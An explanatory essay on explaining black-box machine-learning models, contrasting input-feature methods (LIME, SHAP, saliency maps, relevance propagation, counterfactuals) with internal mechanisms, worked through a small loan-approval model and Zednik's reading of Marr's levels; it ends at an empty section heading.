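# What it means to explain a black-box model: citing the features it responds to, or its internal mechanisms

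## What makes a model a black box?

A machine-learned model is a mathematical function that a computer fits to examples and then applies to new cases. Banks use such models to score loan applications, hospitals use them to flag suspicious scans, and chatbots run on them. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose internal workings they do not know or do not understand, and many of the most accurate models fit that description. Research on explaining these models is called explainable AI. Much of this research identifies the features that a model's output depends on, such as an applicant's income or a patch of an image, without describing what happens between input and output. Other research studies the model's internals directly. Comparing the two approaches first requires specifying what knowledge is missing when a model is a black box, and who lacks it.

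### How training sets the parameters

Suppose a bank wants a model to decide loan applications. For each applicant, the model receives two values: x1, which is 1 if the applicant's income is high and 0 if not, and x2, which is 1 if the applicant has no past default and 0 otherwise. The model approves the loan when both values are 1 and refuses it otherwise. A programmer could write that rule in one line, but in machine learning, developers instead supply past cases with the right answers, called labels, and a learning algorithm searches for a function that reproduces those labels.

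*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes how the search works for neural networks, which consist of many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies each value it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a function that acts roughly as a threshold. The weights are the network's main parameters. Developers fix the arrangement of the units and choose a loss function, which measures how far an output f(x) is from the label y. A common choice is the squared loss, (y − f(x))². The algorithm, called gradient descent, starts from some initial weights and repeatedly changes them in a direction that lowers the average loss on the training examples. Developers then test the network on examples not used in training, and usually deploy it if it does well.

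The loan model is small enough to train by hand. Suppose it computes a score s = w1x1 + w2x2 and approves when s is above 1/2. Both weights start at 0.6, and the first example is an applicant with a high income and a past default, whom the bank refused (x1 = 1, x2 = 0, y = 0). The score is 0.6, so the model wrongly approves, with a loss of 0.36. The slope of that loss with respect to w1 is 1.2. With a step size of 0.1, the algorithm lowers w1 to 0.48, which is enough to turn the approval into a refusal. It leaves w2 unchanged because x2 was 0. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average loss is lowest when both weights equal 1/3, and repeated small steps bring them there. An applicant with both points in their favour then scores 2/3, one with a single point scores 1/3, and one with neither scores 0. The bank chose the examples, the form of the score and the threshold, but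 nobody chose the value 1/3 for the weights.

The same holds for models of any size. Zednik (2019) notes in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers choose the type of system, the learning algorithm and the data, but do not typically set the parameter values. To that extent, they do not determine how the system solves its problem. Zednik sees this as the great advantage of machine learning, because training can find subtle solutions that people would be unlikely to think of. But people may not understand those solutions.

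### Why reading the parameters may not help

Anyone who knows the two weights and the threshold can say why the loan model refused somebody. Kimi K3.1 Pro is far larger. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active in any one inference, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model's weights in November 2026 for anyone to download, but reading them all at one parameter a second would take almost 89,000 years, and reading only the active ones would take about 3,300.

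A list of a network's weights is hard to interpret partly because it is long, and partly because, as Zednik points out, parameters interact nonlinearly. The effect of one weight depends on the values of many others, so the list does not show what each contributes. What a network has learned from its data may also lie in patterns across many units that do not map neatly onto single weights. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2008) quotes a remark by the physicist Steven Weinberg about water that applies here too. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass would produce a mountain of tape, and one would still have to work out where in the tape to find turbulence or temperature.

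*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) accepts that deep neural networks are fully transparent in a mathematical sense, but says that we cannot know which algorithm a network carries out, because the algorithm formed during training. This seems too strong. Building a network does not reveal its algorithm, but researchers can still work out parts of it afterwards.

Knowing the training procedure does not make a trained model understandable either. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) finds nothing mysterious in the procedure, which students often program in a first course, and places the opacity in the trained network. Stein and Raidl think training is opaque too, since designers with full access to the process may still not understand why the weights develop as they do, partly because small differences in the starting weights can lead to very different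 results. The two positions are compatible, because a simple rule for updating the weights can still change them in complicated ways over the course of training. The question of why a model refused a loan, though, is about the trained model rather than its training.

### Opaque to whom, and when

The standard definition of opacity comes from a debate about computer simulation. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) traces the idea to a 2004 book by Humphreys, who made it more precise in 2008. In his later definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if and only if, at t, X does not know every epistemically relevant element of the process.

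On this definition, opacity is a lack of knowledge, so a system is always opaque to someone rather than in itself. The loan model is transparent to the developer who knows its weights and threshold, but opaque to an applicant who has received only a letter of refusal. If someone at the bank explains the model to the applicant, it can stop being opaque to them without changing at all.

The definition applies regardless of why someone doesn't understand the model. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) lists deliberate concealment, lack of technical training, and the size or complexity of the model as possible reasons. Publishing the weights would end the concealment but wouldn't make the model smaller or simpler.

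Humphreys left the key phrase "epistemically relevant" fairly open. He wrote that what counts as relevant depends on the kind of process and on the person, since one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention. Zednik is more specific. He takes an element to be something like a step between input and output, and considers it relevant if the person can cite it to explain another element or the final output. Different people therefore need different elements. A bank teller has to know that a date of birth is entered as year, month, day. A regulator has to know whether the system links a foreign birthplace with high risk, and an engineer could know every weight of a large network without being able to tell whether it does.

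Humphreys also defined a stronger condition, under which a process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. Zednik takes "impossible" to mean impossible in practice, given limited time, money and computing power, so better tools could make fewer processes essentially opaque. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects to tying opacity so closely to people's limits and argues that some of it has other sources. A model with trillions of parameters is essentially opaque to every human being if every arithmetical step is relevant, but it may not be if a few higher-level facts are enough to explain what it does.

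### What an explanation can cite

An explanation cites one thing to explain another. Suppose the bank's model refuses a woman with a high income and a past default. We can explain the refusal by citing an *input variable*, a value the model received (x2 was 0). We can also cite an *environmental feature*, the thing in the world that the variable stands for (she once defaulted on a loan), or an *internal variable*, something the model computed between input and output (the score s was 1/3, below the threshold of 1/2).

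In ordinary cases people switch between the variable and the feature without noticing, but the variable's value may not match the feature. If a clerk mixed up two files, x2 may be 0 for a woman who has never missed a payment. The value of x2 then explains the refusal, even though she never defaulted.

They can also differ in what they reveal. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that screened applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School in London in the 1970s and 1980s. Its inputs did not include ethnicity, yet it discriminated against ethnic minorities through their surnames and places of birth. An accurate list of the input variables that lowered an applicant's chances would therefore not mention ethnicity. To infer from the list that ethnicity mattered, a reader would need to know something about who has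 which surnames, and the program does not contain that knowledge.

Internal variables raise a different difficulty because inputs and outputs do not show them. Another model might count the points against an applicant, m = (1 − x1) + (1 − x2), and approve when m is 0. It would make the same decision as the bank's model on every possible application without computing s. In large networks, an internal variable may also have no everyday name. Humphreys later wrote of "representational opacity" in machine learning, and *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) connects this with features that a network constructs and that may have no clear meaning even to scientists in the field.

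Explanations also differ in what they explain. Guidotti and colleagues call an explanation *local* if it gives the reasons for one decision, and *global* if it covers the logic of the whole model, with all its possible outcomes. Either kind can cite any of the three.

| The explanation cites | Local: why did the model refuse this woman? | Global: how does the model decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Input variables | x2 was 0 | It approves exactly when x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 |
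| Environmental features | She has a past default | It approves people with a high income and no past default |
| Internal variables | s was 1/3, below the threshold of 1/2 | It adds x1/3 and x2/3 and compares the sum with 1/2 |

A true local explanation reveals little about the model's overall behavior. "She has a past default" would be equally true of a model that ignored income altogether. One can see the difference by checking all four possible inputs, but nobody can check every possible photograph or paragraph of text.

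### Two questions, and a puzzle

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) divides the field's efforts differently, by the question they try to answer. Work on *transparency* addresses "how does the model work?", and work on *post-hoc explanation* addresses "what else can the model tell me?".

Lipton found three things that people mean by transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For linear models, for example, one can prove that training will reach a single solution. The loan model's score meets all three criteria, but Lipton denied that simple types of model do so automatically. A deep enough decision tree is harder to follow than a small neural network.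 A weight that looks meaningful may also mislead, since the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also receives the patients' ages.

Post-hoc explanations come after training and don't change the model, so they don't reduce its accuracy. They include verbal justifications, pictures, and comparisons with similar cases. Lipton observed that people's accounts of their own decisions are also post-hoc, since people may explain a decision through a different process from the one they used to make it.

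Lipton warned that the division between transparency and post-hoc explanation is not absolute. "Post-hoc" describes when an explanation is made, not what it cites, so a researcher who traces the internal variables of a trained network is also working after the fact. Lipton's "transparency" requires some grasp of the mechanism, whereas the opposite of Humphreys's opacity requires knowledge of whatever is relevant to the person asking, which may or may not include the mechanism.

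In practice, explanations of black-box models tend to cite input features, although the metaphor suggests looking inside the model. Guidotti and colleagues present their survey as a classification of approaches to "open" black box models, but it reports that data-mining researchers are more interested in explaining decisions, even without understanding the details of how the systems work. The five widely used methods that *XAI-Arena* (2026) picks out all give their results in terms of input features. Of 15 language-technology experts interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), eight had used SHAP and seven had used LIME, both of which score parts of the input. SHAP was also the most used method in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), with 17 uses. These samples are small, and there is a growing body of work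 on internal mechanisms, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) surveys alongside the simpler methods.

Still, people who ask what happens inside a black-box model are usually told about its inputs. The woman who was refused hears about her loan history, which is not part of the model. Either that does not explain the model, or one can explain a model without describing its inside. Zednik takes the second view when he recommends "looking out" at the environment.

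## How do explanation methods end up citing the input?

Suppose the bank's model refuses a man with a low income and no past default, so x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. Researchers can explain this decision with several well-known methods. Some only require them to submit applications and read the results, while others require every weight in the model. Yet all these methods produce a statement about the man's income and record.

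The loan model is small enough to apply each method by hand. Its decision, f(x1, x2), is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The model approves only when both values are 1, so f equals x1 times x2. Suppose the four combinations of income and record are equally common. The model then approves one applicant in four, so its average output is 0.25.

### LIME: fitting a simple model nearby

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME looks for a weighted sum that roughly matches the model's behavior on inputs that resemble one particular input. Such a sum may exist even when the model is too complicated to describe as a whole, just as a complicated curve can look almost straight close up.

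The researcher first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise. For a text, the parts are usually words, even if the model works with embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that stand for words. For a photograph, they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called super-pixels, although the model receives three colour values for every pixel. LIME then makes many altered copies of the input by deleting random words or greying out random patches, and runs the model on each copy. Let z be an altered copy and z′ the list of ones and zeros that records which parts it keeps. LIME fits a linear function g, with one coefficient per part, that makes this sum as small as possible:

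Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

D(x, z) is the distance between the copy and the original input x. The weight π(z) gives closer copies more influence, and σ sets how quickly that influence falls with distance. LIME also limits how many parts can have nonzero coefficients, to keep the result readable. The coefficients are the explanation and form an *input attribution*, a score for each part of the input that measures its contribution to one particular output.

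For the refused man, the parts are "low income" and "clean record". There are only four possible applicants, so we can query the model on all of them instead of sampling. Suppose each changed value halves an applicant's weight, which corresponds to a σ of about 1.2. The man has weight 1, the two applicants who differ from him in one respect have weight 1/2, and the one who differs in both has weight 1/4. The best linear fit gives low income a coefficient of −2/3 and clean record a coefficient of +1/3. According to this explanation, his income counted against him, and his record counted half as much in his favor.

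These numbers depend on σ, which sets the size of the neighbourhood, even though the model stays the same. If all four applicants count equally, the coefficients are −1/2 and +1/2. As σ shrinks towards zero, they approach −1 and 0, because a higher income is the only single change that would get this man approved.

Ribeiro and colleagues also applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It classified 94% of the posts held back from training correctly. But for one post, the explanation gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. LIME picked out "Posting", but finding out why it mattered required looking at the training data. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

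The choice of parts also limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned pictures as "retro". No list of patches can explain its output, since the tint is in all of them.

### Shapley values and SHAP: sharing out the output

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all give explanations of the same form, a constant plus one number for each feature that is present:

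g(z′) = φ0 + φ1z′1 + … + φMz′M

They then asked which numbers would satisfy three conditions. *Local accuracy* requires the numbers to add up to the model's output. The LIME fit above fails this condition, since it gives the refused man 1/9 where the model gives 0. *Missingness* requires a feature absent from the input to get zero. *Consistency* requires that if a feature contributes at least as much in one model as in another, whatever other features are present, its number for the first model is not lower than for the second.

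Lundberg and Lee proved that only the Shapley values satisfy all three. Lloyd Shapley introduced these values in a 1953 paper on how to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the features, and the proceeds are the model's output.

To calculate them, imagine learning the applicant's values one at a time and noting how the expected output changes at each step. The size of the change can depend on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all orders. Write v(S) for the expected output when one knows only the features in the set S, and d for the number of features. The value for feature i is then

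φi = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The loan model needs only four values of v. With nothing known, the expected output is 0.25. Knowing only that the man's income is low brings it to 0, since the model approves nobody with a low income. Knowing only that his record is clean raises it to 0.5, since half the people with clean records have high incomes. When both are known, it is 0.

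| Order | Change due to income | Change due to record |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.25 to 0, or −0.25 | 0 to 0, or 0 |
| Record first | 0.5 to 0, or −0.5 | 0.25 to 0.5, or +0.25 |
| Average | −0.375 | +0.125 |

The two averages add up to −0.25, which is the man's output of 0 minus the average output of 0.25. The attribution therefore explains why he did worse than the average applicant. Comparing him instead with an approved applicant, who has a high income and a clean record, gives a difference of −1, with Shapley values of −1 for income and 0 for the record.

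Sarpong and Commey (2026) make the same point with the same function, x1 times x2, in their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. In their example both values are 1, which here means an approved applicant. Each feature gets a credit of 1/2 if the credit is measured from an input of two zeros, but x2 gets all the credit if it is measured from an input where only x1 is 1. Both results are correct because each explains the change from a different starting input.

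An attribution also depends on which output it explains. The score s = x1/3 + x2/3 is linear, so if the inputs are independent, each input's Shapley value is its weight times its difference from its average. That gives −1/6 for income and +1/6 for the record. They cancel out because the man's score of 1/3 is the average score. An attribution for the score therefore shows him as a typical applicant, though the model refused him.

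Exact Shapley values are expensive because the number of sets doubles with every feature. Twenty features already have more than a million sets. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed ways of estimating them, under the name SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. The general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted linear function as LIME does, but with weights derived from the three conditions. A set z′ that contains |z′| of the M features gets the weight

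(M − 1) / [C(M, |z′|) |z′| (M − |z′|)]

where C(M, |z′|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fit has to be exact there. In the loan example, the function must give 0.25 when nothing is known and 0 when everything is, and the two remaining sets count equally. The best fit is again −0.375 and +0.125.

Most models cannot process an application with a blank in it, so Kernel SHAP estimates v(S) by filling the blanks with values from other cases and averaging the outputs. This assumes the inputs are independent, which is true of the two coins but rarely of real incomes and defaults.

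### Gradients and relevance: working backwards through the network

Researchers who have the whole network can avoid running it on thousands of altered inputs. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on the score for a class such as "dog". In a linear model the ranking would be easy, because each pixel has one weight. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a given image I0 one can approximate its class score S with a linear function:

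S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I0

The vector w holds the slope of the score with respect to each pixel value. Training uses backpropagation, which works back from the output layer by layer, to calculate slopes with respect to the weights. For a saliency map, the weights stay fixed and a single backward pass continues to the pixels. The map shows the size of each pixel's slope or, in a colour image, the size of the largest slope among its three colour channels.

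Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on 1.2 million images with labels that named an object but did not give its position. They then used the saliency maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. This was a fair result for a network that wasn't trained to locate objects, and it indicates that the pixels to which the network's output is most sensitive often lie on the object.

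A slope describes the effect of a very small change, which may not be what the person asking wants to know. The loan model's decision jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so its slope for the refused man is zero for both inputs. The slope of the score is 1/3 for both inputs for every applicant. Sarpong and Commey give an example of a similar problem with a smooth function, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Raising x from 0 to 1 increases the output by about 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only about 0.034, which makes x look unimportant.

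Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, also work backwards, but they distribute the output itself. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) begins by giving the output unit a relevance equal to the model's output. Each unit then passes its relevance to the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. If unit i has activation ai and its connection to unit k has weight wik, then k passes back to i

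Ri←k = Rk × aiwik / Σh ahwhk

where h runs over all the units that feed into k. Suppose k has relevance 0.6 and a total input of 2, made up of 3 from one unit and −1 from another. It passes 0.9 to the unit that contributed 3, and −0.3 to the unit that worked against the total. Each unit adds up what it receives and passes it on in the same way, until the relevance reaches the pixels. Nothing gets lost on the way, so the total in every layer equals the output.

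If the contributions to a unit almost cancel out, the formula divides by a number close to zero and the relevances become very large. A common remedy is to add a small term, ε, to the denominator. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses this version for the final layer of networks that classify images of tissue, and colours pixels red if they support the class and blue if they count against it. *What is relevant in a text document?* applies the method to text and computes one relevance value for each input variable and each possible class.

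For the loan model, Bach and colleagues would want an output that is positive for approval and negative for refusal. Subtracting the threshold from the score produces one, which for the refused man is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. His clean record contributed 1/3 to the score and his low income contributed nothing. The −1/2 comes from the threshold and belongs to neither input. In their own linear example, Bach and colleagues divide such a constant equally among the inputs. Doing the same here gives 0 − 1/4 = −1/4 for income and 1/3 − 1/4 = +1/12 for the record.

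### Counterfactual explanations: changing the decision

Attributions divide up the output the model gave. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, instead proposed telling people what would have led to a different output. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them they would have got it with an income of £45,000. More generally, a counterfactual explanation states that the model gave its output because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have given another output if those variables had taken other values and the rest had stayed the same.

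For the refused man the explanation is "with a high income you would have been approved". One can find it by changing each of his values in turn and running the model again. In a model with many inputs, a great many changes would reverse the decision, and Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest. They keep the model's weights fixed and search for an input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

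where y′ is the desired output and d measures how far x′ is from the person's real data x. They raise λ step by step until the model's output is close enough to y′. The search resembles training, except that it adjusts the input instead of the weights.

The result depends heavily on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing the absolute change in each variable by that variable's median absolute deviation, which is its typical distance from its median, and adding up the results. A £5,000 change in income then counts as small if incomes vary widely. Adding up absolute changes also favours solutions that alter only a few variables, which are easier to communicate.

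They tried this on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam (LSAT) score and their race. For each of five students, they searched for input values that would have produced an average predicted grade. With an ordinary squared distance, the search returned values for race such as 0.3 and −0.4, although the data contained only 0 for white and 1 for black. When they allowed only 0 and 1, a student with a grade average of 2.7 would have needed an average of 8.4. With the recommended distance, the same student needed only a higher LSAT score, 34.9 instead of 18.3.

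Both black students got an explanation that included being white. The network would have predicted an average grade for one of them if the student had been white and had scored 33.5 on the LSAT instead of 28. This shows that the network's predictions depended on race. The explanations for the three white students did not mention race, but Wachter and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from that, because a counterfactual covers only some of the facts on which a decision depends. Similarly, the refused man's explanation mentions only his income, but even a high income would not have got him the loan if he had defaulted in the past. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals, which would help but would also make the explanation longer.

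The same kind of search is less useful for explaining image classifiers, because it finds pixel changes that people can barely see but that completely alter the classification. Researchers call these changes adversarial perturbations and usually look for them to fool a model. "If these pixels had been very slightly different, the model would have given another answer" is a true counterfactual, but a person learns almost nothing from it. Wachter and colleagues concluded that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for images until researchers could better describe what makes an image realistic.

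### What a method needs and what its explanation cites

These methods need very different access to the model, but their explanations all cite the same kind of thing.

| Method | Access it needs | What the explanation cites | Result for the refused man |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Queries only | Words, image patches or other parts of the input | Low income −2/3, clean record +1/3 |
| Kernel SHAP | Queries, and data on other cases | Input variables | Income −0.375, record +0.125 |
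| Gradient saliency | Slopes, which the network's weights determine | Pixels or other input variables | Score: 1/3 for each input |
| Relevance propagation | All weights and activations | Pixels, words or other input variables | Income −1/4, record +1/12 |
| Counterfactual explanation | Queries, though slopes speed up the search | Changes to input variables | With a high income, approval |

An explanation is *behavioural* if its only evidence is inputs and outputs. It is *environment-citing* if it cites input variables or the things in the world they stand for, regardless of what access to the model was needed to find them. A LIME explanation is both. A heatmap from relevance propagation is environment-citing but not behavioural, because producing it requires the model's weights.

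Relevance propagation calculates a value for every internal unit before it reaches the pixels, but the heatmap leaves these values out. Grad-CAM, another popular method for images, comes closer to citing internals. According to Sarpong and Commey, it scores positions in one of the network's last layers and then enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. The user sees a coloured patch over a dog's head, although the method scored internal variables.

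Counterfactual explanations can similarly hide the use of a model's internals. Wachter and colleagues promise explanations "without opening the black box", and the recipient learns nothing about how the model works inside. But they searched for these explanations with Adam, an algorithm for training neural networks that relies on gradients. Someone without the weights could find the same explanation through a slower search that only queries the model.

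Access to a model's internals can make explanations faster to compute. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one output of a large image network with LIME, whereas a saliency map takes one backward pass. SHAP also has fast versions for particular types of model. TreeSHAP, for example, uses the structure of decision trees to calculate exact Shapley values that would otherwise take an impractical number of queries.

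Access to a model's internals can also change the numbers in an explanation. The alternative loan model that counts the points against an applicant, m = (1 − x1) + (1 − x2), makes the same decisions as the bank's model, so LIME and SHAP explanations of the decisions are identical for the two models, however many queries they use. Relevance propagation uses the internal totals. If the alternative model approves when 1/2 − m is positive, the refused man gets −3/4 for income and +1/4 for his record, three times the values he gets from the bank's model. The explanation reflects a difference in the mechanism, but a reader could not work out what the difference is from these two numbers alone.

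Recent classifications of explanation methods differ. Sarpong and Commey group attribution methods by their mathematics: Shapley values, integrals along a path, gradients and other backward passes, and perturbations of the input. They argue that every method depends on choices that users rarely see, such as what it means for a feature to be absent, or what to compare the input with. The loan example needed several such choices, including the width of LIME's neighbourhood, the comparison group for SHAP and the equal division of the threshold in relevance propagation. Sarpong and Commey leave out counterfactual explanations, which do not divide an output among the features.

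Karimi (2026), in *Position*, sorts methods by the question they address. LIME, SHAP and saliency maps come under "How?", along with mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal variables. Counterfactuals come under "Why (not)?". Zednik instead counts heatmaps and LIME as ways to find out what a system does and why, and keeps "how" for the states between input and output. Zednik's usage suits LIME better, because LIME gives the same result for any two models with the same outputs and so cannot show how either model produces those outputs. Karimi lists the path from inputs to outputs and the internal mechanisms as separate questions, but putting them in one group makes it easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other.

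### Why the input is the usual vocabulary

The mathematics does not require an explanation to cite the input. Sarpong and Commey mention Neuron Shapley, which uses the Shapley formula with a network's internal units as the players. Integrated gradients, a technique that adds up slopes along a path from a reference input to the actual one, can be applied to internal units in much the same way, using a method called conductance. A researcher can calculate how much unit 4,017 contributed to a refusal, but the result means nothing until someone finds out what that unit responds to.

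Input features are easy to cite because people can already name or recognize them. A bank's data has a column called "income" before any model is trained on it, and people can recognize a patch of a photograph by looking at it. Zednik imagines a loan model that has learned to combine its inputs into something like the category "foolhardy", which it applies to a person who once fell for a Ponzi scheme. Such a category might explain a refused loan better than any single input, but the model wouldn't supply a name for it. Even inputs sometimes have to be translated into terms people understand, which is why LIME cites words when the model works with embeddings.

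Citing the input also lets people compare models. A bank choosing between a neural network and a set of decision trees can give both the same applications and check which inputs affect each one's decisions. The network's internal variables don't correspond to those of the trees, and even the two tiny loan models have none in common. Ribeiro and colleagues argued for methods that work on any model partly because they allow such comparisons, and partly because they would also work on models nobody had built yet.

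Companies have their own reasons to prefer explanations about inputs. A vendor who sells access to a model can let customers query it without giving them the weights. Wachter and colleagues list trade secrets and the risk of people gaming the system among the obstacles to explaining a model's internal logic. They present counterfactuals as a way around such obstacles, which makes counterfactuals attractive to anyone drafting legal requirements. Zednik argues that people own their data, while the provider owns the processes that handle it. Ownership may be a good reason not to disclose the internals, but it doesn't affect whether an explanation without them is complete.

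Finally, people can act on inputs. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and none of these requires knowing the model's internal logic. The man the bank refused can check whether it recorded his income correctly, and he can try to earn more, but he can change s only through x1 and x2.

How useful the explanation is to him depends on which of these he does. A counterfactual changes one variable and holds the others fixed. This works well for correcting a clerical error, because the other entries in his file stay the same, but less well for a change in his life. If he takes a better-paid job in another city, his address and length of employment will change along with his income, and a model that also uses those inputs may still refuse him.

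## Why might citing the environment explain a model?

Zednik's case for "looking out" comes from research on vision. In the 1970s, the neuroscientist David Marr thought his field was preoccupied with the behavior of individual cells and was neglecting the problem those cells solve. Zednik thinks people who try to explain machine-learned models can make the same mistake.

### Marr's levels and four questions

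Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of *Vision*, described three levels for analysing a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn one into the other. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

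One of Marr's examples was a cash register, which adds prices. It may store them as decimal or binary numbers, add the last digits first and carry the rest, and use wires and transistors. Marr also asked why it adds the prices instead of multiplying them. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a page of course notes, lists four properties of addition that explain this, and each matches something shoppers expect. Buying nothing costs nothing. Neither the order in which the cashier scans the goods nor splitting them into two piles changes the bill. Returning an item cancels its price. If the register multiplied, a single free item would reduce the whole bill to zero. An engineer could establish that the machine adds by tracing every wire, but explaining why it should add requires knowing how shoppers expect to be charged.

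Zednik turns the three levels into four questions: what, why, how and where. The bank's loan model approves an application exactly when both inputs are 1 (what). It adds a third of each input and compares the sum with 1/2 (how), and it runs on a particular chip in a particular data centre (where). The "why" question takes longer to answer, and Zednik's argument depends on the answer.

### Why-questions and the match between f and f′

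Many of Marr's readers paid little attention to the "why". In *Marr on computational-level theories*, the philosopher Oron Shagrir (2010) argued that it has its own role in explanation. On his reading, answering the "why" means explaining why the function a system computes is appropriate for its task. One does this by showing that the relations between the system's states resemble the mathematical relations between the things those states represent.

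Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, illustrate this with a brainstem network that helps to control eye movements. The network receives signals that encode how fast the eye is moving and integrates them, adding up the velocity over time, to produce signals that encode where the eye should be. It integrates, rather than multiplying or factorising, because the distance an eyeball travels is the integral of its velocity. The relation between the two kinds of signal has the same form as the relation between the eye's velocity and position.

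Zednik writes f for the function from a system's input states to its output states, and f′ for the regularity that holds between the corresponding things in the world. f relates what philosophers call vehicles, the states that represent, and f′ relates contents, the conditions those states represent. Answering a what-question requires finding f, while answering a why-question requires finding an f′ and showing that f corresponds to it.

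Stereo vision shows why an explanation has to include facts about the world. An object appears in slightly different positions on the two retinas, and the brain uses the difference, called disparity, to judge distance. To do so, it must match each spot in one image with the right spot in the other. If each eye sees four identical dots, there are 16 possible pairs, and only four are correct. Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed that the visual system looks for a pairing in which each dot has at most one match and the disparity changes smoothly almost everywhere. This works because a point on a surface is in only one place at a time, and because the bumps and dips in most surfaces are small compared with the distance to the viewer.

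Shagrir and Bechtel (2014), in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, ask what would happen in a world of spiky objects. The same neurons could carry out the same calculation there, but they would no longer find the right pairs. A complete description of the neurons would therefore be true in both worlds, although the calculation solves the problem in only one. I think this is the best argument for looking outside a system, because no further detail about the mechanism could explain why the calculation succeeds in one world and fails in the other.

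For the loan model, f is x1 times x2. Its training labels were the bank's own past decisions, so the corresponding f′ is the fact that the bank lent to people with a high income and no past default, and to nobody else. In Zednik's version of the example, the training data record whether earlier applicants repaid their loans, so f′ would be a fact about who repays. The two versions could produce identical weights, but the answers to "why?" would differ, and only the second answer would give the bank a reason to trust the model's decisions.

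### Who asks what

Since opacity is a person's lack of relevant knowledge, Zednik asks what each person connected with a model needs to know. He takes their roles from a 2018 classification by Tomsett and colleagues and applies them to a bank that uses a model to estimate risk.

| Role | At the bank | Main question | What they need to know, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Tellers who enter applications | What? | Which output the model gives for which entries |
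| Executors | Staff who act on the output | Why? | That a value of 0.794 indicates a high risk |
| Examiners | Regulators and auditors | Why? | Whether the model discriminates against some applicants |
| Decision-subjects | People who apply for a loan | Why? | Which facts about them counted |
| Data-subjects | Earlier applicants in the training data | Why? | What personal information the data contain |
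| Creators | Developers and engineers | How? Where? | Which internal variables to change |

Four of the six roles mainly involve why-questions, whose answers cite people's incomes and histories instead of the model's variables. Zednik concludes that, to make a system transparent, several groups need to look at the environment in which it learned its behavior or in which people now use it, rather than inside the system.

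Creators have to look inside the model because they want to change it. They can always change an output by changing the input, but Zednik expects changes to the states in between to have wider and more systematic effects. Hardware engineers also need to know where a computation happens, for instance to recover data from a self-driving car after a fatal crash.

The assignment of questions to roles is too tidy, and some of Zednik's own remarks conflict with it. He notes that people whose data a company stores "in the cloud" may want to know which country the data are in, which is a where-question. In his conclusion, he lists examiners among those who ask how a system works. Applicants can also need answers to what-questions. If a clerk mistakenly recorded a default for a woman who had never defaulted, telling her that the bank has always refused people with past defaults would only puzzle her.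 She would need to know what value the model received.

A person's question therefore depends on their goal as well as their role. This doesn't undermine Zednik's main claim, which requires only that some of the questions people ask about a model have answers outside it. The spiky world gives good reason to accept that.

### The handwritten digit and the tanks

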